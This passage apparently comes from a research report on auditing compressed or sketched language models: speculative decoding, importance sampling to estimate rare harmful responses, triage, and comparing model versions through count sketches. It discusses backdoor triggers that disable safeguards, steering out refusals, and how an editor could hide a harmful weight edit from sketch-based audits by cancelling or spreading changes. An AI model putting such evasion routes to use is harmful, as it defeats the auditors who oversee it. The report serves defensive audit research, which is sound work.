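The coherence threshold is also close to what random noise would produce. For Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose matrices have the same shapes, random matrix theory predicts a coherent fraction of about 0.55% if every weight has an independent random error of equal size. The pruned copies match this prediction, and even the low-rank errors are only about one and a half times as concentrated. The prediction depends on matrix shape, so a model with different proportions would need a different threshold. For a single matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the predicted fraction is about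 0.78%, so random noise would exceed the current threshold.

Kennedy and Kennedy chose the thresholds using the same six copies that they classify, and they call the thresholds illustrative. They also found that heavier quantization made a model invent steps, so errors from methods other than low-rank compression can also cause this failure.

### Where hashing might fall

Nobody has computed these statistics for a hashed model, but simple arithmetic gives estimates for a count sketch that is read back directly. Its error consists of other weights with random signs, so it should resemble noise, with a coherent fraction near the 0.55% baseline. With exactly eight weights per slot, the error rate is 700%, or 700 times the threshold. The rule rejects a copy only if both numbers are too high, so it would accept this one, even though the copy would almost certainly not work at all. The rule was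 not designed for errors this large, and an auditor should not use it to approve a sketch.

Using the best shared value in each slot reduces the error rate to 87.5% and changes the error's structure. The error is now the missing seven eighths of each original weight, plus some interference from the other seven weights in its slot. The missing part accounts for 49/56, or 87.5%, of the squared error. It has the same patterns as the original matrix, and trained matrices usually have some patterns much stronger than noise would produce. This kind of error could well exceed both thresholds.

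The errors in Kaya's study are also much smaller than these. For normally distributed weights in groups of 64, 4-bit rounding gives an error rate of roughly 0.9%, and the study's doubled errors are about 3.5%. The error from the best shared values is about 25 times larger than that. According to *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), generic noise in a model's parameters may be enough to degrade its safety behaviour. An unrepaired sketch would probably lose its refusals along with most of its other abilities.

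Fine-tuning a sketch to repair it could itself damage safety behaviour. In the *Q-resafe* experiments, fine-tuning on ten harmless conversations was apparently enough to weaken Llama-2's refusals. UltraSketchLLM's repair uses far more text, all from Wikipedia, and the existing experiments are not enough to predict whether the repaired copy would refuse more or less than the original.

In a first test, which would be easy to design, researchers could sketch the same chat model with ten different hash functions, repair each copy in the same way and compare its refusals with the original's on the same prompts. One copy would not be enough because the hash function is chosen at random, like each of Kaya's random errors. Researchers should also put the original through the repair training without sketching it, to separate the effect of the hashing from that of the fine-tuning. If the ten copies'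 refusal rates differed by several points, a developer would have to test every sketch separately, even when the method and settings were identical.

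## Getting the original model's answers with help from a compressed copy

An auditor who doesn't trust a compressed copy's answers can still use it to save work, as long as the original model decides the result. The copy can draft text for the original to correct, produce responses that the auditor reweights using the original's probabilities, or select the prompts worth running on the original. If the copy is bad, using it to draft only wastes time, but reweighting its responses can give a badly wrong estimate, and using it to select prompts can make the auditor miss failures altogether.

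### Speculative decoding

A language model normally runs once for each token it writes, and a GPU spends most of each run reading weights from memory. But if the text already exists, the model can compute its probabilities at every position in a single run. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a faster model, called the draft, write the next few tokens and the original model check them all at once.

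The rule for checking comes from Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) arrived at it independently. Let p(x) be the original's probability for a drafted token x, and q(x) the draft's. The software accepts the token with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

When speculative decoding rejects a drafted token, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), where p is the original model's distribution and q is the compressed copy's. If it accepts the whole draft, the pass that checked the draft also supplies one extra token from the original model.

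The chance that the draft proposes x and the software accepts it is the smaller of p(x) and q(x). Replacements add max(0, p(x) − q(x)), so the total is p(x), whatever q is. In the earlier example, the probability of opening a dangerous answer with "Sure" was 0.0001 for the original and 0.0010 for the copy. As a draft, this copy proposes "Sure" ten times as often as the original would, and the software accepts one in ten of those proposals. If the copy's probability were only 0.00001, the software would accept every "Sure" it proposed, and replacements would supply the missing 0.00009.

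So a behaviour that compression has erased from the draft model still appears at the same rate as in the original. This holds for any draft model, even one that picks tokens at random, apart from small numerical differences that arise when the same calculation is run in different ways.

#### How much time it saves

If the software accepts each drafted token with probability α, independently of the others, and the draft writes γ tokens at a time, each pass of the original yields on average

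(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

tokens. Running the draft also takes time. If one run of it takes a fraction c of the time of one run of the original, dividing the formula by 1 + γc gives the overall speedup. The table shows the results for four drafted tokens.

| Acceptance | Tokens per pass of the original | Speedup, c = 0.25 | Speedup, c = 0.05 | Original's arithmetic per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
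| 50% | 1.9 | 0.97 | 1.6 | 2.6 times |
| 70% | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 times |
| 95% | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 1.1 times |

The c = 0.25 column roughly describes a 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model. *ML-SpecQD* (2025) points out that such a copy should run almost four times as fast as the original, because it has a quarter of the data to read. At 50% acceptance, drafting with this copy would make generation slightly slower than using no draft. If the original rejected everything, each pass would still produce one correct token, at half the normal speed. A sketch that must rebuild its weights for every token would have a much higher c and might never save time.

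A very fast draft model can help even when its predictions are poor. In a translation test, Leviathan and colleagues used a lookup table that predicts each token from the one before it. The original model accepted only about 20% of the table's tokens, but the table took almost no time to use, so translation still ran 1.25 times as fast as with the original model alone.

The last column of the table matters for large audits. The original model checks five positions in every pass, however many tokens it keeps, so it does more arithmetic per token than usual. The extra arithmetic adds no time while the GPU is waiting for memory, as Leviathan and colleagues assume. But an auditor collecting a million responses can generate hundreds at a time, using each reading of the weights for all of them. Arithmetic then becomes the bottleneck, and speculative decoding may save little time or even slow the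 audit down. It is better suited to long tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as tests of AI agents.

#### Predicting acceptance

The probability of acceptance at each position is one minus the total variation, so a fidelity score can predict the speed before anyone builds the system. Felicio tested this with mathematics problems on 43 pairs of original and draft models. The draft was a compressed copy of the original in 23 pairs and a smaller related model in the other 20. Total variation measured on fixed text predicted the average acceptance probability during sampling with a mean error of 1.3% for the compressed copies and 1.0% for the smaller models.

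Felicio then ran two Qwen3 models in vLLM with a total of 12 drafts on mathematics and coding problems. When the models always chose their most likely token, predictions from total variation had mean errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL divergence had errors of 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and about 18% to 22% on code. With random sampling, the errors from total variation rose to as much as 7.7%.

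The formula assumes that disagreements between the models are independent, but they tend to come in clusters. As a result, it overestimated acceptance in all 43 pairs, by a little over two percentage points on average. The draft with the highest acceptance rate also isn't always the fastest. The largest measured speedup was 2.48 times. Choosing drafts by total variation and file size achieved between 85% and 100% of the best available speed, because quantized models don't run faster in exact proportion to their size.

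#### Which drafts people use

A search of arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no draft model with hashed weights, and none of Felicio's drafts used hashing. The overviews in *Dovetail* (2024) and *Trees from Marginals* (2026) cover smaller models, copies that skip some of the original's layers, and small modules that reuse the original's activations, but not hashing. The closest example is *Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach* (2026), which uses one set of weights to draft several successive tokens. In one comparison, sharing the weights raised the acceptance rate of the first drafted token from 81.04% to 85.55% but reduced peak memory during training by only about 1%.

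Quantized drafts are common. In *BitNest* (2026), a draft with 4-bit weights achieved an average acceptance of 95.2%, but the model checking it was an 8-bit version, so the output follows that version's probabilities rather than the 16-bit original's. Compressing a draft saves little when the draft is already small. *NarrowSpec* (2026) quantized a small module built for drafting, which lowered acceptance by 2.3% to 3.4% and made generation at most 7% faster, less than the 9% gained by halving the module's width.

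#### Settings that remove the guarantee

Some serving software can accept drafted tokens that the exact rule would reject. Sharma (2026), in *When Is a Draft Accepted?*, lists TensorRT-LLM and SGLang among the programs that offer this. One such rule accepts a drafted token if its probability under the original model is more than a set fraction of the probability of that model's top choice.

Suppose the fraction is one half, and the original gives "I" a probability of 0.60 and "Sure" 0.35. If the original always took its top choice, it would begin every response with a refusal. Under the relaxed rule, the software accepts "Sure" whenever the draft proposes it, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.60. Whether the user gets a refusal then depends on the draft. An auditor who wants the original's behaviour should turn such settings off. If customers receive responses generated with them on, the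 auditor should test the original and the draft together.

Even under the exact rule, changing the draft changes which tokens the software draws, though not their probabilities. So to reproduce a dangerous response word for word, an auditor has to keep the original model, the draft and the random seed. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) describes a variant in which the choice of draft doesn't affect the text.

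### Importance sampling

Speculative decoding can make each response cheaper, but a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses still takes about 10,000 responses to appear once. Importance sampling reduces that number. The auditor draws responses from a different model, called the proposal, which should show the behaviour more often, and then corrects for the difference. The estimate of the original's rate from k responses is

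(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i),

where h is 1 for a dangerous response and 0 for any other, and p and q are the probabilities that the original and the proposal give to the whole response. Harmless responses add nothing to the sum, so the original only has to score the dangerous ones, with one pass for each.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the original model's responses is dangerous, and the proposal produces each dangerous response 100 times as often. Among 500 responses from the proposal, about five will be dangerous. Each counts as 1/100, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. Finding five by sampling the original would take about 50,000 responses.

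#### Estimates from a steered model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made their proposals by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They removed part of the refusal direction described earlier, which produced a model similar to the original that complied with harmful requests more often.

Angell and colleagues tested five chat models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests. Importance sampling matched the rates from direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many responses. They report that 500 responses are enough to estimate rates near one in 10,000.

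The evidence is weakest at that lowest rate, one in 10,000. Directly sampling 10,000 responses at that rate finds one case on average and has a 37% chance of finding none, so the reference values near it are noisy. They are also too high on average, because the comparison leaves out requests for which direct sampling found no cases. The agreement is more convincing for rates near one in 1,000, where the reference contains about ten cases.

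The method also needs access to the weights and relies on an AI judge to recognize harmful responses. If the judge misses a kind of harm, the estimate leaves it out.

#### When the proposal is a poor copy

If the proposal makes every dangerous response r times as likely, the variance of the estimate is about a/(r × k), where a is the original model's rate of dangerous responses and k is the number of responses sampled. To match the variance of direct sampling, the auditor needs a hundredth as many responses if r = 100 and 100 times as many if r = 1/100.

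Suppose the original's rate is again one in 10,000, and compression has made the behaviour 100 times rarer, or one in a million. An auditor who draws 10,000 responses from the copy has a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous ones and estimating a rate of zero. In the other 1% of cases, the auditor will usually see one, which the formula counts as 100, so the estimate is 1%, a hundred times too high. The formula is still right on average, but almost every auditor would conclude that the model is safe.

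A standard check on importance sampling would miss a rare behaviour that the copy never produces. The check is that the ratio p/q should average about 1 across all responses, including harmless ones. If the missing behaviour makes up one in 10,000 of the original's responses, the average falls to about 0.9999, too small a drop to distinguish from noise.

Even with a good copy, the number of responses needed grows quickly with their length, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the logarithm of that product is roughly normally distributed and unrelated to whether the response is dangerous, the mismatch multiplies the number needed by about e^(2 × KL), where KL is the divergence over the whole response. The 5.70-bit copy of Qwen3-8B described earlier had a KL of 0.0023 nats per token, so the factor is about 1.6 for 100-token responses and about 10,000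 for 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

Angell and colleagues reduce the mismatch by having the steered model write only the first few tokens and the original model write the rest, so the ratios for the later tokens are exactly 1. They also blend the original model's probabilities into the steered model's at each token.

A simpler precaution limits how much a bad copy can harm the estimate. The auditor draws half of the responses from the original and half from the copy, and weights each response by p divided by the average of the two models' probabilities. No weight can then exceed 2, so the auditor never needs more than twice as many responses as with direct sampling. Sampling from the original also covers responses that the copy can't produce, for example because its sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens. If the auditor sampled only from the copy, those responses would be missing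 and the estimate could stay too low however many responses the auditor collected.

A compressed copy needs fewer resources to generate text, but there is no particular reason to expect it to show dangerous behaviour more often. A 4-bit copy that has lost most of its refusals, like several in Kadadekar's tests, might be a better proposal than a faithful one. Steering a compressed copy could both save resources and make dangerous behaviour more frequent, but Angell and colleagues steered the original model and did not test this.

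### Triage

Triage means running every prompt on the copy, then running the original only on the prompts where the copy's response looks suspicious. Suppose the original fails on 100 of a million prompts. The copy's responses look suspicious on 5,000 prompts, including 80 of those 100. Auditors then run the original on 5,000 prompts instead of a million and confirm 80 failures.

Each confirmed failure is a real failure of the original model, so triage gives a reliable minimum for the number of failures, but no maximum. In this example it misses 20 failures, and nothing in the results shows that they exist.

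As a safeguard, the auditor can also run the original on some of the prompts that the copy passed. In a random 10,000 of the 995,000 passed prompts, the auditor would expect to find 0.2 of the 20 missed failures, and would have about an 82% chance of finding none. By the 3/N rule, finding none only shows that the failure rate among the passed prompts is probably below three in 10,000, which allows for almost 300 missed failures. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20, the auditor would have to run the original on about 138,000 of the passed prompts. That is still far fewer than the full million, but far more than the 0.5% that triage alone appeared to need.

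If the random check finds a failure, that failure represents about 100 prompts, so the estimated total rises from 80 to about 180. As with importance sampling, the estimate is right on average, but a single rare case can dominate it.

A better measure of the copy is the share of known failures it flags. The auditor has to find these failures using the original model, as in an acceptance test. If the copy flags 80 of 100 known failures, its true rate on failures of that kind is probably between about 71% and 87%. Its rate on kinds of failure that nobody has found could be much lower.

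The example also assumes that each prompt either always causes a failure or never does. If the 100 prompts each cause a failure half the time, one run of the original on every prompt finds about 50. With triage, even a perfect copy flags only about 50 of them in one run, and the original then fails on about 25 of those. To avoid this loss, the auditor can draw several responses per prompt from both models, or flag any prompt for which the copy assigns more than a small probability to a dangerous opening. Both require more runs of the original.

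Triage is most dangerous when the compressed copy has lost the behaviour being audited. Triage then sends very few prompts to the original model, so the audit uses little compute and its results look reassuring.

### Estimating rare events without a copy

Several methods estimate rare behaviour directly on the original model, so they don't depend on how closely a compressed copy matches it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. They used models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true values, but allowed each method they tested only 65,536 runs.

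Two of their methods apply importance sampling to the inputs, using gradients to find ones that make the target token more likely. Two others, called activation extrapolation, fit a probability distribution to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and estimate the rare event's probability from the distribution's tail. The better of these splits each list of activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. Importance sampling was the most accurate, but both approaches beat ordinary random sampling.

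Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue extrapolation. If a model output the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would fail. Yet the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A hidden trigger in a language model could be similarly hard to find. Their experiments did not come close to testing such a case, however. They covered only single output tokens, and each input token was random and independent of the others, unlike real text.

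#### Scoring the estimates

Judging such methods requires deciding which errors matter most. Wu and Hilton's penalty is t − log t − 1, where t is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs using the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

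*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaced this with a penalty that stays finite at zero and has an adjustable setting for how much more heavily it counts underestimates than overestimates. The paper also introduced a method that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, the method splits an event with a probability of one in a million into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the software keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, duplicates them and varies the duplicates slightly.

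On Wu and Hilton's test, when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method did best because it tends to overestimate. The methods that search for inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens. A safety auditor might therefore reasonably prefer the recombination method, even though it is less accurate.

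Some of the reference values are uncertain. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four cases, so the standard error is about 48%. The new method can also find activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate, and nobody has shown that it works on models with more than four layers.

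#### Forecasts for larger numbers of queries

Jones and colleagues worked with much larger models, including several versions of Claude. Across all their test sizes for dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

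Most of these forecasts used the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes a single pass to compute. Measuring how often a model gives any useful harmful answer took 100 responses per query, and sometimes 500. To reduce the number of responses, Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling, or stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the ten the forecast uses. A compressed copy could help choose where to stop, but if it wrongly ranked a query low, that query would drop out of the forecast without anyone noticing.

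They also used forecasts to decide whether a cheaper or a more expensive model should write the test queries for a fixed budget. The forecasts chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often correct. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts chose correctly 79% of the time.

The assumption that future queries resemble the test queries is demanding, because small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to create jailbreaks. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would respond harmfully from about one in a million to 19%. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 tries per wording, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully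 at least once to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the most dangerous rewordings.

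## Comparing two versions of a model from small sketches

All the uses of a compressed copy described so far require running it as a model, and a count sketch works badly for that, but it can also serve as a record of the weights. Suppose an auditor holds a 4 MB sketch of the model a developer served in March and receives another of its replacement in June. By comparing the two, the auditor can tell how far the weights have moved, and sometimes which ones. The auditor never needs a copy of either model, which suits a developer worried about theft.

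### Subtracting one sketch from another

Each slot of a count sketch holds a sum of weights with random signs. If two sketches use the same hash functions, each weight goes to the same slot with the same sign in both. Subtracting them slot by slot therefore gives exactly the sketch of the differences:

S(new) − S(old) = S(new − old).

Charikar and colleagues used this property to find the search queries whose popularity had changed most between two periods.

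In the earlier example, the weights 8, 1, −1 and 2 gave slot totals of 9 and 3. If the last weight changes from 2 to 5, the totals become 9 and 6, and subtracting the old totals leaves 0 and 3. The unchanged weights cancel out and no longer interfere, so a sketch that is useless for reading back a whole model can still give good information about a change to it.

### Estimating the distance

The distance between two versions is the square root of the sum of their squared weight differences. To estimate the squared distance, the auditor squares each slot of the subtracted sketch and adds the squares. In the example this gives 0² + 3² = 9, which is correct. If the second weight had also risen by 1, its slot would hold 4 instead of 3, and the estimate would be 16, although the true value is 10. With the opposite random sign for that weight, the slot would hold 2 and the estimate would be 4.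 The two signs are equally likely, so the estimate is 10 on average.

In *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009) derive a variance for such estimates that is close to the one given earlier for weight sharing. With one row of m slots, the variance is at most 2/m times the square of the true squared distance, so the standard error is at most √(2/m) times the squared distance. A million slots of four bytes each take 4 MB and give a standard error of about 0.14% for the squared distance, or about 0.07% for the distance. The bound does not depend on the number of weights, so 4 MB is enough for a 14 GB model or a 2 TB one. With 10,000 slots the error for the squared distance is 1.4%, so an auditor could keep a separate 40 KB sketch for every matrix and see which parts of the model changed most.

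The bound holds for any pattern of changes, but a few concentrated changes can occasionally produce a large error. If only two weights change, and by the same amount, the estimate is exact unless they share a slot, which happens one time in a million. When they do, the estimate is either zero or twice the true value. Weinberger and colleagues also prove a guarantee for very high confidence levels, but because of these rare errors, it requires that no single difference dominate the list.

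The two versions must have the same architecture and store their weights in the same order, because even a reordering that doesn't change what the model computes would produce a large distance. The software should also add the weights in the same order both times, or with extra precision, so that rounding doesn't create differences where no weight changed.

The assumption most likely to fail in an audit is that the changes to the weights don't depend on the hash functions. With 7 billion weights and a million slots, about 7,000 weights share each slot, and anyone who knows the hash functions can change two weights in the same slot by amounts that cancel. The auditor therefore has to keep the hash functions secret from the developer, for example by making both sketches inside an enclave, the protected hardware described earlier.

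### Finding the weights that changed

An auditor can also estimate individual weight changes from the subtracted sketch. With a million slots per row, the typical error of one row's estimate is about a thousandth of the distance between the versions. Whether a changed weight stands out from this error depends on how many others changed. The table covers the case where all the changes are the same size.

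| Number of weights changed | Size of each change, relative to the typical error |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 times |
| 10,000 | 10 times |
| 1 million | equal |
| 7 billion | 1/84 |

One row cannot identify the 100 weights in the top line. Each shares its slot with about 7,000 others, so some 700,000 unchanged weights would also appear changed. With five rows, which take 20 MB, the median can wrongly flag an unchanged weight only if that weight collides with changed ones in at least three rows. Among 7 billion weights, the expected number of such cases is below 0.1.

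Charikar and colleagues add a second pass over the data to measure the leading candidates exactly. An auditor can do this only if someone still has both versions of the model. If only the new version remains, the auditor can estimate an old weight by subtracting the estimated change from the new weight.

Ordinary fine-tuning is closer to the bottom row of the table. Even low-rank fine-tuning, which trains two thin matrices and adds their product to a layer's weights, usually changes nearly every weight in that layer. Searching for individual changed weights is therefore useful mainly for finding targeted edits or corrupted files.

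### Earlier uses in training

Engineers have used the same property to train models. In *FetchSGD* (2020), many devices compute gradients on their own data and send count sketches of them to a server. The server adds the sketches to get a sketch of the total gradient, then recovers only the largest entries and uses them to update the model. It subtracts those entries from the sketch and carries the remainder into the next round, so changes left out of one update can still be applied later.

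In *Compressing Gradient Optimizers via Count-Sketches*, Spring, Kyrillidis and colleagues (2019) used count sketches to compress the running averages of past gradients that optimizers keep for every weight. Count sketches suit these averages because a few entries dominate them. Sketching reduced the memory needed to train a language model from 10.8 GB to 7.7 GB, with little loss of accuracy.

The closest precedent for an audit measures how far copies of a model have drifted apart. Theologitis, Frangias and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Deep Learning via Federated Dynamic Averaging*, have several computers train copies from a common starting point and average them only when they differ too much. Each computer sends the squared length of its own drift and a sketch of that drift. Averaging the sketches gives the sketch of the average drift, and the spread of the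 copies is

average squared drift − squared length of the average drift.

If two copies each move 3 units, the spread is 9 − 9 = 0 when they move in the same direction and 9 − 0 = 9 when they move in opposite directions. A 5 kB sketch with five rows of 250 slots had an error of about 6%, at roughly 95% confidence. The largest model in these experiments had 198 million weights.

### Fingerprints, sketches and full differences

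Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, so for practical purposes matching hashes prove that two files are identical. Saving the same weights in a different file format can change the hash, unless both parties agree to hash the weights in a fixed order. Hashing each matrix separately shows which matrices changed, but this helps little if fine-tuning changed all of them.

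The table compares what an auditor could keep from an old version of a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights. It assumes the auditor has access to the new version or a matching sketch of it.

| What the auditor keeps | Size | Detecting a change | Measuring the distance | Finding changed weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptographic hash | 32 bytes | Any change | No | No |
| Count sketch, one row | 4 MB | Nearly any, if the hash functions stay secret | Within about 0.14% (squared) | With more rows, if few changed |
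| Exact difference from the new version | Up to 14 GB | Any change | Exactly | All of them |

Only the exact difference lets the auditor rebuild the old version and test it. The hash and the sketch work well together because the hash identifies the file and the sketch measures how much a later file differs from it.

### Audits based on weight differences

Recent audits use the difference between two versions for much more than measuring distance. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version for two matrices in every layer. They split each difference into simple patterns, as in low-rank compression, and keep the 20 strongest. Each pattern has a direction in the layer's output. While the fine-tuned model runs, the software measures how closely its activations align with these directions and flags any text whose alignment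 falls outside the range seen so far.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models trained to drop their safeguards when a prompt contained a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, it flagged at least 93% of the responses to triggered prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which they attribute to trigger words also common in ordinary traffic. False alarms stayed below 1% throughout. On three models trained to forget particular topics, the method flagged between 36% and 95% of responses about those topics.

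The method also revealed habits that nobody had planted for a test. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million transcripts through three public models and examined the transcripts with the most extreme alignments. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions associated with emoji, while OLMo 7B had one and Llama 3.1 8B had two. They then gave the models 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. However, the method can find only behaviour that appears in the text it monitors, so it won't reveal a trigger that no one has used.

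#### Whether a sketch would be enough

No published work appears to have tested this method on sketches, so the following is an inference from the arithmetic. The auditor would run the new model in full but have only a sketch of the old one. A single 4 MB sketch of 7 billion weights would lose the directions, because the noise in each matrix would overwhelm the change the auditor wants to analyse.

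Sketches with a million slots for each 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would preserve the strongest directions. If the noise behaves like independent random errors, they would recover a direction that accounts for 10% of the squared change with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the true one. For a direction that accounts for only 0.5%, the similarity would be about 0.43. These sketches would be only eight times smaller than the old weights.

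A different sketch would probably suit this method better. The software could multiply each old matrix by a fixed random matrix with 50 columns and store the result. It could then multiply the new matrix by the same random matrix and subtract the stored result, which gives the weight difference times the random matrix. The columns of that product are random mixtures of the output directions, with the strongest contributing most. For two matrices in each of 32 layers, with 4,096 outputs each, the stored results would take about 52 MB. This sketch should recover the leading directions if they are much stronger than the rest, but someone would have to test how many of the 20 it recovers.

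Other audits need information that a count sketch discards. Fine-tuning always moves the weights, so *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect model's drift with that of a harmless model fine-tuned by the same recipe. Its measure of drift uses the distribution of weight values, which a count sketch does not preserve. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) sets the broader task of answering any plain-language question about how a fine-tuned model differs from its original. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the token scores of two versions and finds traces of fine-tuning even on text unrelated to the behaviour that changed. This comparison requires the auditor to run both versions or to have stored the old version's scores on the same text.

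### Why distance does not measure behaviour

When Kaya reversed the rounding errors in 4-bit chat models, the models' behaviour moved in the opposite direction, although their distance from the originals stayed exactly the same.

There is also no natural scale for what counts as a large distance. In *FDA-Opt*, Theologitis, Samoladas and Deligiannakis (2025) used sketches of about 10 KB for a 1 GB model to track the spread between copies of language models during fine-tuning. The spread could change by one to three orders of magnitude within a single run, and it differed greatly between training algorithms. They advise comparing values only within the same run. An auditor could likewise compare an update with earlier updates to the same model, but a threshold taken from another model would be of little use.

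A small edit can also go undetected when it is made alongside a routine update. Suppose fine-tuning moves each of 7 billion weights by 0.0002, for a total distance of about 17. Someone also adds 0.23 to one weight, which connects a unit to the first token of a harmful answer. The unit has an activation of 10 on a rare phrase, so the edit raises the token's score there by 2.3 and makes the token about ten times as likely. The edit adds only 0.02% to the squared distance, well below the sketch's error of 0.14%.

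A sketch with several rows would still reveal this edit, because 0.23 is about 14 times the typical error of a single estimate. But the same person could spread a change of the same total length over 4,096 weights, in proportion to the activations that the phrase produces. If those activations also have a combined length of 10, the score rises just as much, while a typical weight changes by only about 0.004, a fifth of the typical error. Neither the distance nor the search for single weights would then reveal the edit, so the auditor would have to test the new model's behaviour to find it.
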